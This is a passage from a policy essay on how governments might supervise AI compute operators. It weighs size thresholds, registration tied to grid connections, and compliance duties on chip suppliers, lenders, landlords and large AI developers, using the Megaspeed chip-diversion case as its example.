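Banks and phone companies need official permission to operate, while the illegal chemical plants had every reason to avoid officials. Most small compute operators are probably more like small banks, with a lawful business and too few compliance staff. But a rule also has to cover the few that resemble the chemical plants, which a system designed for honest firms may miss.

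Small firms remained harder to oversee than large ones in every case, but each regulator found someone else to do part of the work, such as a national authority or another phone company. A compute regulator could do the same.

### A size threshold with delegated supervision

A central agency could supervise every operator above a size threshold and leave the rest to local authorities, as the euro area does with banks. The threshold might be 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the world total. If the five hyperscalers hold 71% of the total, at most 58 other operators could be that large, so the agency would examine no more than 63 firms, and probably far fewer. This would restore much of the advantage of a concentrated market, because with so few firms the agency could have officials who knew each one well.

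The smaller operators would still need supervisors. The euro area already had national bank regulators when it created a central one, but no American state routinely examines compute operators. States that compete for data centres also have reasons to regulate operators leniently.

Delegation is harder across borders. The European Central Bank has legal authority in every country where it supervises banks, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security has none over Singapore's police, who investigated whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's own laws.

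An operator could also divide its chips among several companies. The blacklist covers Megaspeed, its parent and four affiliates in South-East Asia, so a threshold applied to each company separately might have missed some or all of them. Officials would need to add up the chips of all companies under common control, which requires knowing the companies' real owners.

The threshold would also need regular changes. If the world's compute tripled in a year, 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 0.5% of the total to about 0.17%, and many more operators could exceed a threshold fixed at that number. If the agency instead kept the threshold at 0.5%, an operator could have almost 300,000 H100-equivalents and remain outside central supervision. That operator could run the same training jobs however much other operators had grown, so a threshold for dangerous training should not rise just because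 they have. The agency could use a percentage threshold to keep its workload steady, and also supervise any operator that rents one customer enough chips for a frontier training run.

### Registration before connection

Unlike the companies on the American phone register, compute operators don't depend on connections to each other, but a large one does need electricity. A government could forbid grid companies from supplying a data centre above 10 megawatts unless its operators were on a register.

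This requirement would give officials a list of large sites and a penalty that operators would take seriously. It would also keep working if the number of operators grew, because each local grid company would check its own customers. It would be most useful for new sites, because cutting off an existing one could stop the work of tenants that had done nothing wrong.

But electricity records often list the landlord of a data centre rather than the company running the chips. Megaspeed rented space in other companies' data centres, so the grid's customers would usually have been its landlords. For a register to be useful, landlords would have to name every company that runs chips in their buildings. Even then, a 10-megawatt rule would miss sites of about one megawatt, and almost any rule based on electricity would miss a marketplace seller with a few servers.

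Registers, including the phone register, can also list accurate names without showing who is in charge. Huang left Megaspeed's board in November 2023, according to Cheong, but during the police investigation Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described her as the company's chief executive and one of its main controllers.

Malaysia has shown how a government can use connections once it knows the names of the companies involved. A day after the United States blacklisted the seven companies, Malaysia announced that its investment agency would advise every data centre in the country not to host or serve them (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Officials could reach the data centres quickly without knowing where all the chips were. But this was only advice, and it came after the investigation had identified the companies.

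Registration could also apply to the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include location verification. This could help officials find missing hardware without relying on an operator's inventory. Location verification would not show who was renting the chips or what they were running on them, and older chips might lack the feature.

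### Duties on suppliers

The supply of AI chips would remain concentrated even if thousands of companies operated them, so Nvidia's sales records would still cover much of the market. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access uses this concentration by requiring chip exporters to check their customers carefully, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. Data centres and foreign chip factories have the same duty.

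This works much like the restriction on the raw material for CFC-11, which officials could enforce without finding every illegal plant. But unlike a raw material, an AI chip isn't used up in production, so it can work for years after the supplier stops deliveries.

The Megaspeed case also shows the risk of relying on a supplier's checks. In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inspections had found all the hardware where it should be. The next month it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but didn't give the number of chips. Nvidia had told American officials that it visited eight data centre operators, and two of those operators said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

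The supplier also has a conflict of interest, since strict checks could drive away a large customer. A regulator could reduce the conflict by choosing the inspectors itself, or by making suppliers report every sale to a common database. Server makers and distributors would have to report their sales as well.

### Duties on lenders and landlords

Neoclouds' lenders can set conditions that a regulator might struggle to enforce. A bank that accepts chips as collateral wants to know that they exist and where they are. It could require an independent inventory every few months, and a government could require the bank to send the results to the regulator. The regulator might then be able to monitor dozens of neoclouds through a few banks.

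Landlords have similar influence. Tom's Hardware reported that Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant. Bridge was then trying to raise about $6 billion for expansion in Thailand and increase a Malaysian loan to at least $5 billion. A suspected smuggler among its tenants could have worried the lenders, although the timing doesn't prove that Bridge acted for that reason.

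A lender, however, mainly cares about getting its money back. It would notice if 10,000 chips disappeared, but it has little reason to ask what the chips are computing if the tenant pays on time. An operator can also borrow from someone who wants the rule broken, or do without a bank. Two entries in Megaspeed's records from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $3.64 billion from Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. A duty on banks may miss an important source of finance when a customer supplies that much money.

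### Duties on large tenants

A few AI developers use much of the world's frontier compute, and that would still be true if they rented it from 200 operators. A regulator could require each developer to list every operator it uses, with the amount and location of the compute, and to rent only from operators on the register. Anthropic's list, for example, would include several neoclouds along with Amazon and Google. Operators would then have to register to get a major developer's business.

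Requiring developers to report their own training runs would restore a short list of firms to contact about the largest runs. It would also help with a run spread over many sites, because the developer would know the total even if no operator did. But oversight would again depend on developers' own reports, which the proposals for using compute operators were meant to avoid. It would also do nothing about a developer that hides its identity or rents through an affiliate.

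An operator's customer list can be misleading because a listed customer may be the operator's own affiliate. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that about $300 million of the agreements in Megaspeed's records were between its own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Someone reading only the Malaysian subsidiary's contracts might have seen the Singapore subsidiary as the customer and learned nothing about who was using the chips.

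Comparing records from different companies would catch some of these problems. Suppose a supplier, a lender and a large tenant each had a 50% chance of revealing an unreported cluster. If their information were independent, the chance that at least one revealed it would be 87.5%. If all three had copied the operator's own inventory, the chance would still be 50%. A regulator would therefore gain more from three separate counts, including one by an on-site inspector, than from three companies certifying the same spreadsheet.
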